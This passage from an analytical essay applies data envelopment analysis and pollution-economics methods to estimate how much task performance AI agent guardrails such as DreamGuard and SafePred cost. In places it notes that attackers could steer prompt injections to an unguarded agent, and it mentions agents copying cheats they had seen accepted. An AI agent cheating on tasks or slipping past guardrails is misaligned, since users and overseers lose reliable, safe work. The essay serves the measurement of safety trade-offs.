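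When harm is concentrated in a few tasks, DEA can predict a level of safety that no dispatcher would achieve, because safety is often not an average over tasks. Suppose a severe accident happens on 0.5% of tasks under configuration A and never under configuration B, and the company measures safety by the probability of getting through 1,000 tasks without one. That probability is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%, for A and 100% for B. A straight line between them predicts about 50% for an even split. But 500 tasks still go to A, so the actual probability is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%. The split does halve the expected number of accidents, from 5 to 2.5, but that helps little if the company can't tolerate even one.

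Mixing also assumes that the two routes don't affect each other. If both agents work in the same repository, a file that the unguarded one deletes is missing for the guarded one too. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied cheats they had seen accepted, suggest that bad behavior could also spread between routes.

Attackers are a more serious problem because they don't pick their route at random. If one kind of ticket always goes to the unguarded agent, an attacker can write that kind of ticket. Secret random dispatch helps against a single attempt, but someone who can keep trying will eventually reach the less safe route. In the worst case, the mixture is only as safe as its less safe part, while its performance is still the average of the two. In that case, if the less safe part also performs better, the company would do better to use it for everything.

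Simar and Wilson note that the economists Koopmans and Farrell also questioned convexity, and that data from several industries have failed to support it. They describe a test that splits the sample at random, estimates average efficiency with DEA in one part and FDH in the other, corrects both averages for bias and rejects convexity if the gap is too large. A handful of configurations is too few for this test, so it is better to report both estimates and treat the difference between them as the part of the result that depends on mixing. Where attackers matter, FDH should be the main estimate.

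### Returns to scale

The condition that the weights sum to one also prevents the program from scaling configurations up or down as it mixes them. Without this condition, as in the original linear programs of 1978, DEA assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs yield twice the outputs. Banker, Charnes and Cooper added the condition in 1984, creating the version with variable returns.

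Constant returns make no sense for percentage scores. In the invented table, the light guardrail completes 80% of tasks for $1.20. Scaled up to a budget of $1.90, it would complete 127% of tasks at a safety level of 111%. A study that uses success rates and safety rates should therefore keep the condition.

Scaling is more plausible for totals. A company that doubles its computing budget can probably run twice as many tasks, complete twice as many and have about twice as many accidents. This holds only if reviewer time doubles too, and a company with two reviewers soon reaches its limit. Simar and Wilson treat constant returns as an empirical question and also describe a test for them. An analyst who wrongly assumes constant returns will measure distance to a frontier that nobody can reach.

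### One agent with seven guardrails and with none

The online experiment in *DreamGuard* suits these methods because only the guardrail changes. The agent is always GPT-5.1 in a simple tool-calling loop of at most six steps, with simulated tools. The first section compared two of the guardrails, SafePred and DreamGuard, on the experiment's 48 unsafe and 52 benign cases. The full decomposition under both estimators follows. Losses are in percentage points of utility, and small mismatches come from rounding.

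| Configuration | Safety | Utility | Naive cost | FDH: frontier cost | FDH: inefficiency | DEA: frontier cost | DEA: inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.75% | 94.23% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 31.25% | 90.38% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| SafePred | 41.67% | 67.31% | 26.9 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 1.6 | 25.3 |
| GuardAgent | 50.00% | 76.92% | 17.3 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 2.2 | 15.1 |
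| PolicyGuard | 50.00% | 80.77% | 13.5 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| TRACES | 56.25% | 90.38% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% | 90.38% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% | 90.38% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |

Only the undefended agent and DreamGuard are undominated, so the FDH frontier has a single step. Utility is 94.23% up to a safety level of 18.75%, and 90.38% from there to 72.92%. SafePred's safety level is in the second range, so FDH gives the same split as the direct comparison with DreamGuard, with 3.8 points of utility lost along the frontier and 23.1 lost to inefficiency.

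DEA joins the two undominated points with a straight line. SafePred's safety level is (41.67 − 18.75) / (72.92 − 18.75) = 42.3% of the way from the less safe point to the safer one, so the frontier utility there is 94.23 − 0.423 × 3.85 = 92.6%. The frontier cost falls to about 1.6 points and the inefficiency rises to about 25.3. Along the line, utility falls by about 0.07 points for each point of safety gained. This is a rough first estimate of the shadow price, the performance given up for one more unit of safety.

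AgentDoG-1.5, TRACES and TS-Guard have zero inefficiency under FDH even though DreamGuard dominates all three, because FDH, as used here, measures only how much utility could rise. These guardrails could instead gain 41.7, 16.7 and 6.3 points of safety, respectively, without losing any utility. Operations researchers call such leftover gains slack and usually look for them with a second calculation. Without that calculation, a configuration with zero inefficiency may still be dominated.

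Counting delay as a resource would not help SafePred. In a separate offline test on ASSE-Security, the benchmark that supplied the 100 cases, SafePred took 19.4 seconds per call and DreamGuard took 0.016 seconds. DreamGuard was the fastest of the seven guardrails tested, which did not include TS-Guard.

Because DreamGuard's developers ran the comparison, the frontier is worth redrawing without their guardrail. TS-Guard then takes its place. The FDH figures for SafePred stay the same, and DEA gives a frontier cost of 1.8 and an inefficiency of 25.1. The frontier now ends at a safety level of 66.67%, which means three more unsafe cases than with DreamGuard. The result doesn't depend on TS-Guard either, because TRACES has the same utility and is also safer than SafePred. If all three are missing, PolicyGuard becomes the best comparator, and FDH splits SafePred's loss evenly between frontier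 cost and inefficiency, at 13.5 points each. A company that had tested only the weaker guardrails would therefore have greatly overestimated how much utility it had to give up for safety.

Removing DreamGuard doesn't remove every advantage its developers had. They searched over several of its settings, while the competitors used their released versions or published procedures, without extra tuning for this comparison. Some of the competitors' estimated inefficiency may come from this lack of tuning. It still counts as inefficiency, since a competent deployer could recover those points, but it is weak evidence about the guardrail's design.

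The frontier cost is less certain than the inefficiency. Ignoring chance variation, a better configuration that nobody tested could only increase SafePred's FDH inefficiency. The frontier cost, however, is the difference between two estimates, and either may be too low. If a better guardrail could match the undefended agent's utility, the true cost at SafePred's safety level would be below 3.8 points. If a better scaffold could raise the undefended agent's utility above 94.23% without helping guarded agents, the true cost would be higher. The data include only one undefended agent, which counts as fully efficient because it has the highest utility.

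No observed configuration exceeds 72.92% safety, but a switched-off agent can be added to the data without an experiment. It completes nothing and harms nothing, so it has 100% safety and 0% utility. With this point included, DEA estimates that a company requiring 90% safety could get about 33% utility by running DreamGuard on a random 37% of tasks and refusing the rest. FDH gives 0% utility. Neither figure is a serious forecast of what good engineering could achieve at 90% safety, and they mostly show how little the data can support there.

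The DEA estimate for SafePred depends on sending 57.7% of tasks to the undefended agent and 42.3% to the one with DreamGuard. Of the 48 unsafe cases, 20 are prompt injections. If the attackers behind those 20 can always reach the undefended agent, and each configuration is as safe on injections as on other cases, the mixture's safety falls from 41.7% to about 32%. If attackers could steer all 48 cases, safety would fall to 18.75%, the same as with no defence, while utility would be 92.6%, below the undefended agent's 94.23%. For this benchmark, the FDH split of 3.8 and 23.1 is more defensible.

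### Earlier frontiers for language models

Researchers applied DEA to language models before agents were common. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 models, some trained at several learning rates. The inputs were training time and the logarithm of the number of trainable parameters. The outputs were speed and the average score on GLUE, a set of nine tests of English sentence understanding.

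The assumption about returns to scale can change efficiency scores a lot. A version of RoBERTa, a neural network widely used at the time, had the best GLUE score, 0.830. Under constant returns its efficiency was 0.501, meaning that it should have needed only about half its inputs to reach that score. A far simpler model, built on fixed word vectors, scored 0.408 on GLUE and was fully efficient. Under variable returns both were efficient. Measuring model size by its logarithm makes constant returns even harder to justify, because doubling the logarithm means squaring the number of parameters.

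Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of inputs and outputs is subjective. They also follow a rule of thumb that a study needs at least twice as many units as inputs and outputs combined, because otherwise nearly every unit ends up on the frontier. The invented table at the start of this section has four input and output columns, so it would need at least eight configurations. It has only four configurations, and three of them are efficient under FDH.

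More recently, *CP-Agent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied DEA to agents. The study compared methods for solving programming-contest problems, with average cost per problem as the input and the share solved as the output. It used variable returns and drew a separate frontier for each of three language models. The paper's own agent lies on all three. This result is weaker than it may seem, because under variable returns the most accurate method is on the frontier whatever it costs, since no mixture of less accurate methods can match its accuracy. The study doesn't measure safety.

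In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 language models on one day in March 2026 and ran DEA with price as the only input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the only output. Two models were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. The mean efficiency was 0.087, and 88.7% of models had an efficiency below 0.2.

With one input, one output and constant returns, a model's DEA efficiency is its quality per dollar divided by the highest quality per dollar in the sample. Quality in Du's data runs from 35 to 95, less than a threefold range, while input prices run from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. A model that scores 95 would have to cost less than three cents to match one that scores 35 and costs one cent. The efficiency score therefore ranks models mostly by price. The ranking didn't change when Du altered the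 quality scores by 20%, which is consistent with quality having little effect. It did change when Du switched to variable returns (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.772).

### Waste or unmeasured quality

Buyers probably pay for things that the quality score misses, so a mean efficiency of 0.087 doesn't necessarily mean that they waste more than 90% of what they spend on language models. A low price per token is irrelevant to someone who needs a program repaired if the model can't repair it. The most expensive sellers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have average efficiencies of 0.039 and 0.115, which Du attributes to premium pricing, not inferior technology. Du calls for future work with several measures of quality.

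The same ambiguity applies to oversight. An inefficiency score includes every difference that the chosen columns leave out, whether bad engineering or an unmeasured benefit. A lower score after adding the missing benefit as a column is weak evidence on its own that the benefit explains the inefficiency. Each new column adds a constraint to the linear program, so estimated inefficiency can only fall or stay the same, even if the column is pure noise. A better check is whether the configuration also does badly on other tasks.

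SafePred's developers designed it for agents that operate a computer, so a test with simulated function calls may put it at a disadvantage. *DreamGuard* also reports offline tests on four benchmarks, which measure how many unsafe runs a guardrail catches and how many safe runs it flags by mistake. These rates show whether SafePred's weakness extends beyond the function-call test, though they are not the same as safety and utility in a live agent.

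| Benchmark | SafePred: caught | SafePred: false alarms | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 37.0% | 44.4% | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| ASSE-Security | 14.7% | 30.8% | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| AgentDojo | 33.5% | 5.1% | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 37.5% | 1.2% | 74.2% | 13.6% |

DreamGuard dominates SafePred by a wide margin on SafetyDrift and ASSE-Security. On the other two benchmarks, SafePred catches fewer unsafe runs than DreamGuard but raises far fewer false alarms, and none of the seven guardrails tested dominates it. The large inefficiency in the live experiment is therefore partly due to its cases coming from ASSE-Security. A company could reasonably choose SafePred if its work resembles the tasks in AgentDojo and false alarms are a serious problem for it.

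DEA would still place SafePred below the frontier. On AgentDojo, SafePred catches 33.5% of unsafe runs with 5.1% false alarms, while Llama-Guard-4-12B, a general-purpose guardrail, catches 67.4% with 6.3% false alarms. Using Llama-Guard-4-12B on a random 81% of runs and leaving the rest unguarded would catch about 55% of unsafe runs with the same 5.1% false alarms as SafePred. But AgentDojo largely tests prompt injection, and an attacker who found the unguarded 19% of runs would face no guardrail.

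## Measuring the cost of reducing harm with methods from pollution economics

The closest precedent for estimating how much oversight reduces an agent's output comes from studies of coal-fired power plants. Burning coal for electricity also produces sulphur dioxide and fine particles. A plant can clean its smoke, but this takes workers, fuel and equipment that could have produced more electricity. When a clean plant has low output, an economist therefore has to work out whether the cause is pollution control or bad management. Likewise, a guarded agent may complete few tasks because of its safeguards or because it is poorly configured.

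The economists Rolf Färe, Shawna Grosskopf and colleagues published a method for this in 1986. Førsund (2016) writes in *Multi-equation modelling of Desirable and Undesirable Outputs Satisfying the Materials Balance* that, to his knowledge, they were the first to include undesirable outputs in an empirical model of inefficiency. Applying the method to agents is a proposal, and the table shows one way to match its terms to agent deployment.

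| Power plant | Agent |
|---|---|
| Plant | Deployment configuration |
| Electricity | Harmless tasks completed |
| Emissions | Harmful actions that take effect |
| Pollution control (abatement) | Oversight |
| Capital, workers and fuel | Computing and reviewer minutes |
| Sulphur and ash content of the fuel | The model's own tendency to propose harmful actions |

### Harm that comes with the work

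The frontiers in the previous section treated safety as a good that a company can always have less of. Pollution economists instead treat harm as a separate output and make two assumptions about it, which *Productivity and Undesirable Outputs* (Chung and Färe, 1995) states formally. Suppose that with fixed resources an agent can complete y tasks while causing b harmful actions. Weak disposability means that the agent can always cut both by the same proportion, completing θy tasks with θb harmful actions for any θ between 0 and 1. Economists who use this assumption choose not to assume that a producer can cut harm alone, so in their model harm falls only if output falls too, unless the data contain a producer that achieved the same output with less harm. Null-jointness means that a producer can't have any output without some harm, so if b is zero, y must be zero too.

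A small invented example shows what these assumptions imply. Three configurations with the same resources each attempt 100 tasks.

| Invented configuration | Tasks completed | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 5 |
| Middling | 54 | 10 |
| Unrestricted | 80 | 20 |

The frontier runs in a straight line from zero tasks and zero harm up to the cautious configuration, then in another straight line to the unrestricted one. At ten harmful actions, the frontier is at 60 tasks, so the middling configuration is below it.

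How far below depends on the direction of measurement. The directional distance is

**D = the largest β for which (y + βg₁, b − βg₂) is attainable**

where the analyst chooses g₁ and g₂. With g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 0, harm stays at ten and the middling configuration could complete 6 more tasks. With g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 1, it could complete the same 54 tasks with 3 fewer harmful actions. Chung and Färe set g₁ = y and g₂ = b, which raises output and lowers harm by the same proportion. This gives β = 0.081, for a target of about 58.4 tasks and 9.2 harmful actions. An older distance function, due to the economist Ronald Shephard, scales output and harm up together. Its target for the middling configuration is 63.5 tasks with 11.8 harmful actions, which gives no credit for doing less harm.

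A company with a fixed safety requirement should hold harm constant and measure only the change in performance, as the power-plant study does.

### Two frontiers from the same power plants

Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka (2003), in *Estimating Pollution Abatement Costs*, draw two frontiers through the same data. The regulated frontier assumes weak disposability and null-jointness. To find the most electricity that a plant could produce, it compares the plant with mixtures of plants, scaled down if necessary, that pollute exactly as much. The unregulated frontier assumes that plants can get rid of pollution at no cost to themselves, so the comparison admits any mixture that pollutes as much or more. The cost of pollution control is the gap between the two frontiers:

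**cost = price of output × (distance to the unregulated frontier − distance to the regulated frontier)**

In the invented example, the middling configuration is 26 tasks below the unregulated frontier and 6 below the regulated one. Limiting harm to ten actions therefore lowers the frontier by 20 tasks, which is the frontier cost F₀ − F(s) from the first section. The other 6 tasks are lost to inefficiency, and the method excludes them. A simple comparison with the unrestricted configuration would include them and give 26.

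Färe and colleagues assume that a plant's inefficiency is unrelated to its pollution control. This is doubtful for agents, because a poorly designed guardrail can make an agent waste steps and fail tasks it would otherwise have completed. The method would count those failures as inefficiency, even though the guardrail caused them.

The study covers 111 plants in each of 1994 and 1995. Each plant gets at least 95% of its heat from coal. The good output is electricity, and the bad outputs are sulphur dioxide and fine particles. The inputs are capital, employees and the heat content of the coal, oil and gas. The model requires each plant's comparators to burn fuel with the same sulphur and ash content, so that switching to cleaner coal doesn't count as pollution control. The equivalent for agents is to compare configurations of the same AI model, so that switching to a better-behaved model doesn't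 count as oversight.

Färe and colleagues compared their estimates with a government survey of what the plants spent on running their pollution controls. In their model, pollution control reduced output by 0.48% in 1994 and by 0.97% in 1995, when the loss was worth $273 million. In the survey, the plants reported spending $223 million in 1995 on collecting pollutants, or $314 million including disposal.

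The modelled and reported totals for 1995 are reasonably close, but the figures for individual plants differ widely. The model assigns zero cost to 85 of the 111 plants, while every plant but one reported some spending in the broader survey measure. Ten plants account for $226 million of the $273 million. Across all plants, the correlation between modelled and reported costs is slightly negative and not statistically significant. Four plants show how much the two measures can differ.

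| Plant, 1995 | Lost output as a share of generation | Modelled cost | Reported cost, including disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerton | 14.4% | $51.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Mill Creek | 3.9% | $12.9 million | $19.1 million |
| Cherokee | 0% | $0 | $7.7 million |
| Martin Lake | 0% | $0 | $32.1 million |

The similar totals are therefore weak evidence for the method. Part of the difference arises because the two approaches count different things. For example, the model includes the electricity that pollution controls consume, which the survey left out. Some of the zeros probably reflect a shortage of comparable plants, since the model has eleven columns of data for 111 plants and requires an exact match on several columns. A study of agents with as many columns would need far more configurations than most companies could test.

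A company could survey itself in the same way by adding up what it spends on guardrails and reviewers' wages. That would be easier than estimating a frontier, but the total would leave out every task that the agent failed because of the guardrails or human review.

### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Färe and colleagues warn that their estimate may understate the cost because none of the plants was unregulated. American plants had been controlling pollution for decades, so the "unregulated" frontier represents the least regulated technology in use that year. A plant with a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from smoke, has a modelled cost of zero if no other plant produces more from the same inputs. Nineteen plants had working scrubbers in 1995. They accounted for 60% of the spending in the broader survey measure, but only two had a modelled cost above zero. At the Cherokee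 plant, scrubbers used electricity equal to 19% of net output, but the modelled cost was still zero.

This problem is smaller for agents, because a researcher can switch off a guardrail and run the same tasks again. But the model itself has commonly been trained to refuse harmful requests, and if that training also makes it worse at ordinary work, the agent has lost some performance even without the guardrail. Comparing the agent with and without the guardrail can still show how much performance the guardrail takes away, but not how much is lost in making the whole system safe.

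The estimate can also be too high. If plants could cut pollution at no cost, the plants that form the regulated frontier would be inefficient, and the gap between the frontiers would measure their bad management. Suppose someone rewrites the cautious configuration's error messages and it then completes 80 tasks with the same five harmful actions. The estimated cost at ten harmful actions would fall from 20 tasks to zero, because the whole gap was due to inefficiency. Overestimation is probably a bigger risk for agents than for power plants, since rewriting a prompt is much easier than rebuilding a boiler and few configurations have had years of tuning.

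### How well the assumptions fit agents

Weak disposability describes delegating fewer tasks well. If a company gives its agent a random 60% of its tickets and leaves the rest to people, the expected numbers of tasks the agent completes and harmful actions it takes both fall to 60% of their previous levels.

It doesn't describe a well-targeted block. In the shared-cache task described earlier, a rule that protects files in use prevents the harm and lets the agent finish the job. The guardrail data from the previous section are similar: with DreamGuard, the share of unsafe cases that end in harm falls by two-thirds, from 81.25% to 27.08%, while utility falls by only 4% of its original level.

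The power-plant method still works despite that result, because DreamGuard is in the data and the frontier passes through it. But there are no observations at harm rates below 27.08%. In that range, the only way to reduce harm in the model is to scale DreamGuard down, which is equivalent to adding a switched-off agent to the data, as in the previous section. The estimate is probably far too pessimistic, because one more well-targeted rule might reduce harm with a much smaller loss of capability.

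Färe and colleagues also scale every plant in a mixture by one common factor. *Weak Disposability in Nonparametric Production Analysis* (Kuosmanen and Podinovski, 2008) shows with a numerical example that a single factor excludes some feasible production plans and violates the model's assumption of convexity. A separate factor for each producer suits agents better, since a company that runs two configurations can cut the workload of one without changing the other's. Separate factors can raise the regulated frontier but never lower it, so the estimated cost either falls or stays the same.

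Requiring comparators to do exactly as much harm can even put a clearly inferior firm on the frontier. *On modeling pollution-generating technologies* (Murty and Russell, 2010) gives an example with five firms that use the same amount of input. One firm produces 4 units of output and 9 of pollution, and another produces 6 units of each. The first firm is worse on both measures, but no mixture of the others pollutes as much, so weak disposability puts it on the frontier. The same could happen to an agent that damages the repository it is working in and therefore completes few tasks. This problem doesn't arise in the guardrail data because the undefended agent has both the most harm and the highest utility.

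The simple approach, which the previous section used, is to allow comparators that do the same amount of harm or less. Economists call this treating pollution as an input. Murty and Russell (2017) object in *Bad Outputs* that this reverses the effect of coal, because it implies that a plant on the frontier can keep its output constant and pollute less by burning more coal. For agents, it would wrongly imply that broader file permissions make an agent safer. The previous section's calculations avoid this problem only because they hold such inputs fixed or leave them out.

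Null-jointness fits agents less well than it fits coal. An agent with read-only access can answer questions about a repository without being able to delete anything in it. A coding agent might complete most of its 200 harmless tasks and get through all 60 trap tasks with no recorded harm. Its true risk may still be above zero, but the data would contain output with no harm. Null-jointness can fail in manufacturing too. Førsund (2021), in *Rejoinders to the comments on my paper “Performance measurement and joint production”*, describes a carpenter who buys planks of the right size and makes a rough table, leaving no waste in the workshop. A study of agents should therefore drop null-jointness and let any configuration with no recorded harm enter the frontier without adjustment.

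### Separate frontiers for work and harm

Murty and Russell's alternative, which they call by-production, describes a producer with two relations instead of one. The first sets an upper limit on output, given all the inputs and the resources that go into abatement. The other sets a lower limit on pollution:

**b ≥ g(h, a)**

where h is the quantity of inputs that cause pollution, such as coal, and a is the amount of abatement. The minimum g rises with h and falls with a. A combination of inputs, output and pollution is attainable only if it satisfies both relations.

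This changes the explanation of why output and harm rise together. In the weak-disposability account, cleaning up takes resources away from production. Murty and Russell think the more basic cause is that burning more coal produces more electricity and more smoke, even if nobody cleans up. Similarly, an agent that runs more commands with write access will usually finish more tasks and have more chances to break something. A by-production study would list such commands as a cause of harm, separately from resources like reviewer minutes.

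DEA can estimate both relations from the same data by using one set of weights for output and another for pollution. The table applies this to the five firms in Murty and Russell's example. The last two columns follow from the frontiers they derive.

| Abatement | Output | Pollution | Most output attainable | Least pollution attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
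| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The firm with one unit of abatement, which weak disposability put on the frontier, now produces 2 units too little output, though its pollution is as low as that much abatement allows. The firm with three units of abatement produces 3 units too little output and 1.5 units too much pollution. For an agent, too little output would correspond to a scaffold that wastes steps, and too much pollution to a guardrail that misses dangerous commands, and these problems call for different repairs. The table also shows that, along the frontier, cutting pollution from 6 to 3 takes two more units of abatement and lowers the best attainable output from 6 to 4.

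By-production also requires data on abatement. For a scrubber, this might be tonnes of sulphur removed. Oversight is harder to measure, since time spent reviewing doesn't distinguish careful review from inattentive review by someone tired. The model also assumes that more abatement never increases the minimum amount of pollution. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives reason to doubt this for agents, because sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can reduce safety. By-production is therefore more reliable for automated guardrails, or for review that stays well within what people can handle.

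The basic version also assumes that pollution doesn't affect production. An agent that deletes a file may be unable to finish its next task, so each test should start from a fresh copy of the repository.

Defenders of weak disposability argue that their model already includes abatement, even without a separate column for it. As Murty and Russell (2021) summarise the reasoning in *A commentary on "Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs"*, a firm that moves resources into cleaning up has less left for production, so good and bad outputs fall together. They accept that this can describe a simplified version of the technology. Their main objection is that the model still lets a plant use any amount of extra coal without producing extra pollution. More recent work in the weak-disposability tradition responds by assuming that pollution and the inputs that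 cause it fall in proportion.

Førsund reports that Färe and Grosskopf, in their 2021 reply, proposed treating production and abatement as linked stages in a network, which they regard as equivalent to a model with several equations. Førsund, a critic of weak disposability, thinks this could provide common ground. In his version, the first stage produces the good output together with untreated pollution, and the second removes some of the pollution.

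The network model suits agents unusually well because a log can record what happens between the stages, while power plants seldom have such a clean record of each event. In the imaginary coding study, the first stage produced 32 dangerous actions in the trap tasks, and the second let 10 of them through.

Førsund's main objection to weak disposability doesn't apply to software, because it rests on the conservation of mass. If a plant burns a fixed amount of coal, the material in the coal has to end up somewhere, so the plant can't reduce its product and its waste at the same time. When a guardrail blocks a file deletion, no other harm has to take its place, although the agent may try again by another route.

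Estimation may be possible without settling the whole argument first. Dyckhoff (2023), in *Proper modelling of industrial production systems with unintended outputs*, points out that DEA's assumptions need to hold only near the observed best practice, not for everything the technology could do. In the five-firm example, weak disposability and by-production both give a maximum output of 4 at a pollution limit of 3. At a limit of 2, weak disposability allows 2.67 units, by running the firm with four units of abatement at two-thirds of its scale, while by-production with the input held fixed allows only 2. The higher figure is reasonable if an agent's owner can delegate fewer tasks, but not if the agent has to attempt every task.

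### The price of one more unit of safety

Safety has no market price, so we have to infer its shadow price from the frontier's slope. In DEA, the slope comes from the linear program's dual variables, which measure how much the best attainable result would change if a constraint became slightly tighter.

Between the undefended agent and DreamGuard, the shadow price is the slope from the previous section, 3.85 / 54.17, or about 0.07 points of utility per point of safety. The agent with DreamGuard failed two more of the 52 benign cases and avoided harm in 26 more of the 48 unsafe cases, which is one lost task for every 13 harms prevented.

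A company can't apply this ratio directly, because nearly half of the test cases were unsafe. Suppose 1% of its real tasks are dangerous and both rates stay the same. In 10,000 tasks, DreamGuard would lose about 381 harmless tasks and prevent about 54 harms, or seven lost tasks per harm prevented. If 10% of tasks were dangerous, it would lose about 346 harmless tasks and prevent about 542 harms, or 0.64 lost tasks per harm prevented. The shadow price in percentage points is the same in both cases, but the company would lose about eleven times as many harmless tasks per harm prevented when 1% of tasks are dangerous as when 10% are.

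The choice of point on the frontier can matter even more. Li and Ray (2021), in *Opportunity Cost and Employment Effect of Emission Reduction*, warn that shadow prices from DEA are very unstable and may not be unique. DreamGuard's position shows why. Just below its safety level, the price is 0.07 points of utility per point of safety. Just above it, where the only option is to scale the agent down, the price is 90.38 / 27.08, or about 3.3. At DreamGuard itself, any price between these two is consistent with the frontier. A company that used the lower price to predict the cost of going from 72.92% safety to 90% would expect to lose 1.2 points of utility. Along the estimated frontier, it would lose 57. (With FDH, the price is zero on each step of the staircase and undefined at the drops.)

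Li and Ray prefer to choose a target and measure the output lost in reaching it. Their study covers four manufacturing sectors in 36 countries and estimates the cost of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. They note that lost output alone tends to overstate the cost, because a producer that makes less also saves fuel. An agent that attempts fewer tasks likewise uses less computing, and the company should subtract that saving if it expresses the cost in money.

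For the guardrail data, a natural target is to halve the undefended agent's harm rate, from 81.25% to about 40.6%. Along the DEA frontier, meeting this target lowers utility by 2.9 points, if the company can mix the two configurations. Along the FDH frontier, the loss is 3.85 points, because the company has to use DreamGuard for every task, which reduces harm by more than the target requires.

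## Separating chance from inefficiency

Suppose a company tests eight equally safe configurations on the same 52 harmless tasks, and each configuration has exactly a 90% chance of completing each task. By luck alone, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the best of the eight will score 95.5% on average. FDH and DEA treat this best score as attainable. If the configurations use the same resources, both methods will place a typical configuration 5 to 6 points below the frontier, although its true inefficiency is zero.

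Testing more configurations makes this problem worse, because the best score expected by chance rises with the number tested. With twenty configurations, the expected best score is 96.9%. Using more tasks reduces the problem. With 500 tasks, the expected best of eight scores is 91.9%.

Chance can also make a frontier cost appear where none exists. The best unrestricted performance, F₀, is the highest of all eight scores, but F(s) is the highest among the configurations that meet the safety requirement. Suppose that two of the eight meet it, and all eight still have a 90% chance of success on every harmless task. The better of two scores averages 92.3%, about 3 points below the average for the best of eight. This difference appears as a frontier cost even though meeting the requirement doesn't reduce performance.

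The company wants to know the frontier of expected scores, which is also how *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) defines the target when measurements are noisy. The frontier of observed scores can be quite different. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011), a search algorithm looked for the best compromises in a noisy simulation. Evaluating a chosen solution 100 more times gave a range of results, and the apparent frontier consisted of the luckiest outliers from such ranges. AI agents also mistake luck for improvement when they run experiments. On one benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning an unchanged configuration changed the result more than most configuration changes did. Of the agents' 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

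A finite sample of configurations causes the opposite bias, making inefficiency look too small, because the best configuration may be one that nobody has tried. Simar and Wilson describe a correction that splits the sample into random halves and compares average estimated inefficiency in the halves with the average in the full sample. If estimated inefficiency grows with the sample, the true frontier is probably further out, and the correction raises the estimate. For the eight identical configurations, average estimated inefficiency is about 4.1 points in groups of four and 5.5 in the full group, so the correction would raise an estimate that should be zero. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel, since one depends on the number of tasks and the other on how thoroughly people have searched for good configurations.

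### How much of the guardrail result is chance

The 3.85-point frontier cost in the *DreamGuard* experiment is the difference between 49 and 47 completed cases out of 52. For a utility score near 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 52), or about 4 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, their difference has a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95% interval from about −6 to 14 points. The data are therefore consistent with no frontier cost, and also with one more than three times the estimate.

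The scores are not unrelated, however, because both agents attempted the same cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. If dᵢ is the difference between two configurations on task i and d̄ is the average difference over n tasks, the paired standard error, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives it, is

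**SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )**

Tasks that both agents complete or both fail add almost nothing to this sum, so the standard error is small when the agents fail the same tasks. The undefended agent failed three benign cases and the guarded one failed five. If the guarded agent failed the same three and two others, the paired standard error is 2.7 points. If they had no failures in common, it is 5.5 points, slightly larger than the unpaired error. Even with complete overlap, the agents differ on only two tasks, and if they were equally reliable, both tasks would favor the same agent half the time by chance (p = 0.5).

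SafePred's estimated inefficiency, a gap of 12 cases, has much better support, but the strength of that support again depends on how many failed cases SafePred and DreamGuard share. An exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.0005 if SafePred failed all five cases that DreamGuard failed, and 0.017 if it failed none of them. These p-values also need adjusting because SafePred was singled out for having the lowest utility of the eight configurations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, handles this by testing every pair and adjusting the p-values for the number of tests. Eight configurations make 28 pairs, so the simplest and strictest adjustment multiplies each p-value by 28, which gives 0.014 with full overlap and 0.47 with none. Publishing the result of each case would show which figure applies.

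DreamGuard leads TS-Guard, the runner-up, in safety by three of 48 cases, and the two guardrails have equal utility. *DreamGuard* reports that this advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a paired test of case-level results, but a net lead of three cases can't give an exact two-sided p-value below 0.25. The reported result must therefore depend on something beyond these counts, such as repeated runs, or on an approximation that is unreliable with so few cases. Counting each rerun of a case as a separate case would make the p-value too small. *evalci* avoids this problem by keeping all runs of a task together when it estimates the error.

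*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Correct error bars would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Two sources of chance

DreamGuard's developers ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. The undefended agent completed 49 of the 52 benign cases every time, and the agent with DreamGuard completed 47 every time. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of completing each case, it would get the same total in all three runs only about 2% of the time. The agents probably fail mostly the same cases on each run, and the two-case difference is probably real for these 52 cases, though it could disappear with a different set.

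Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of chance. Prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Their variances add up:

**total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question**

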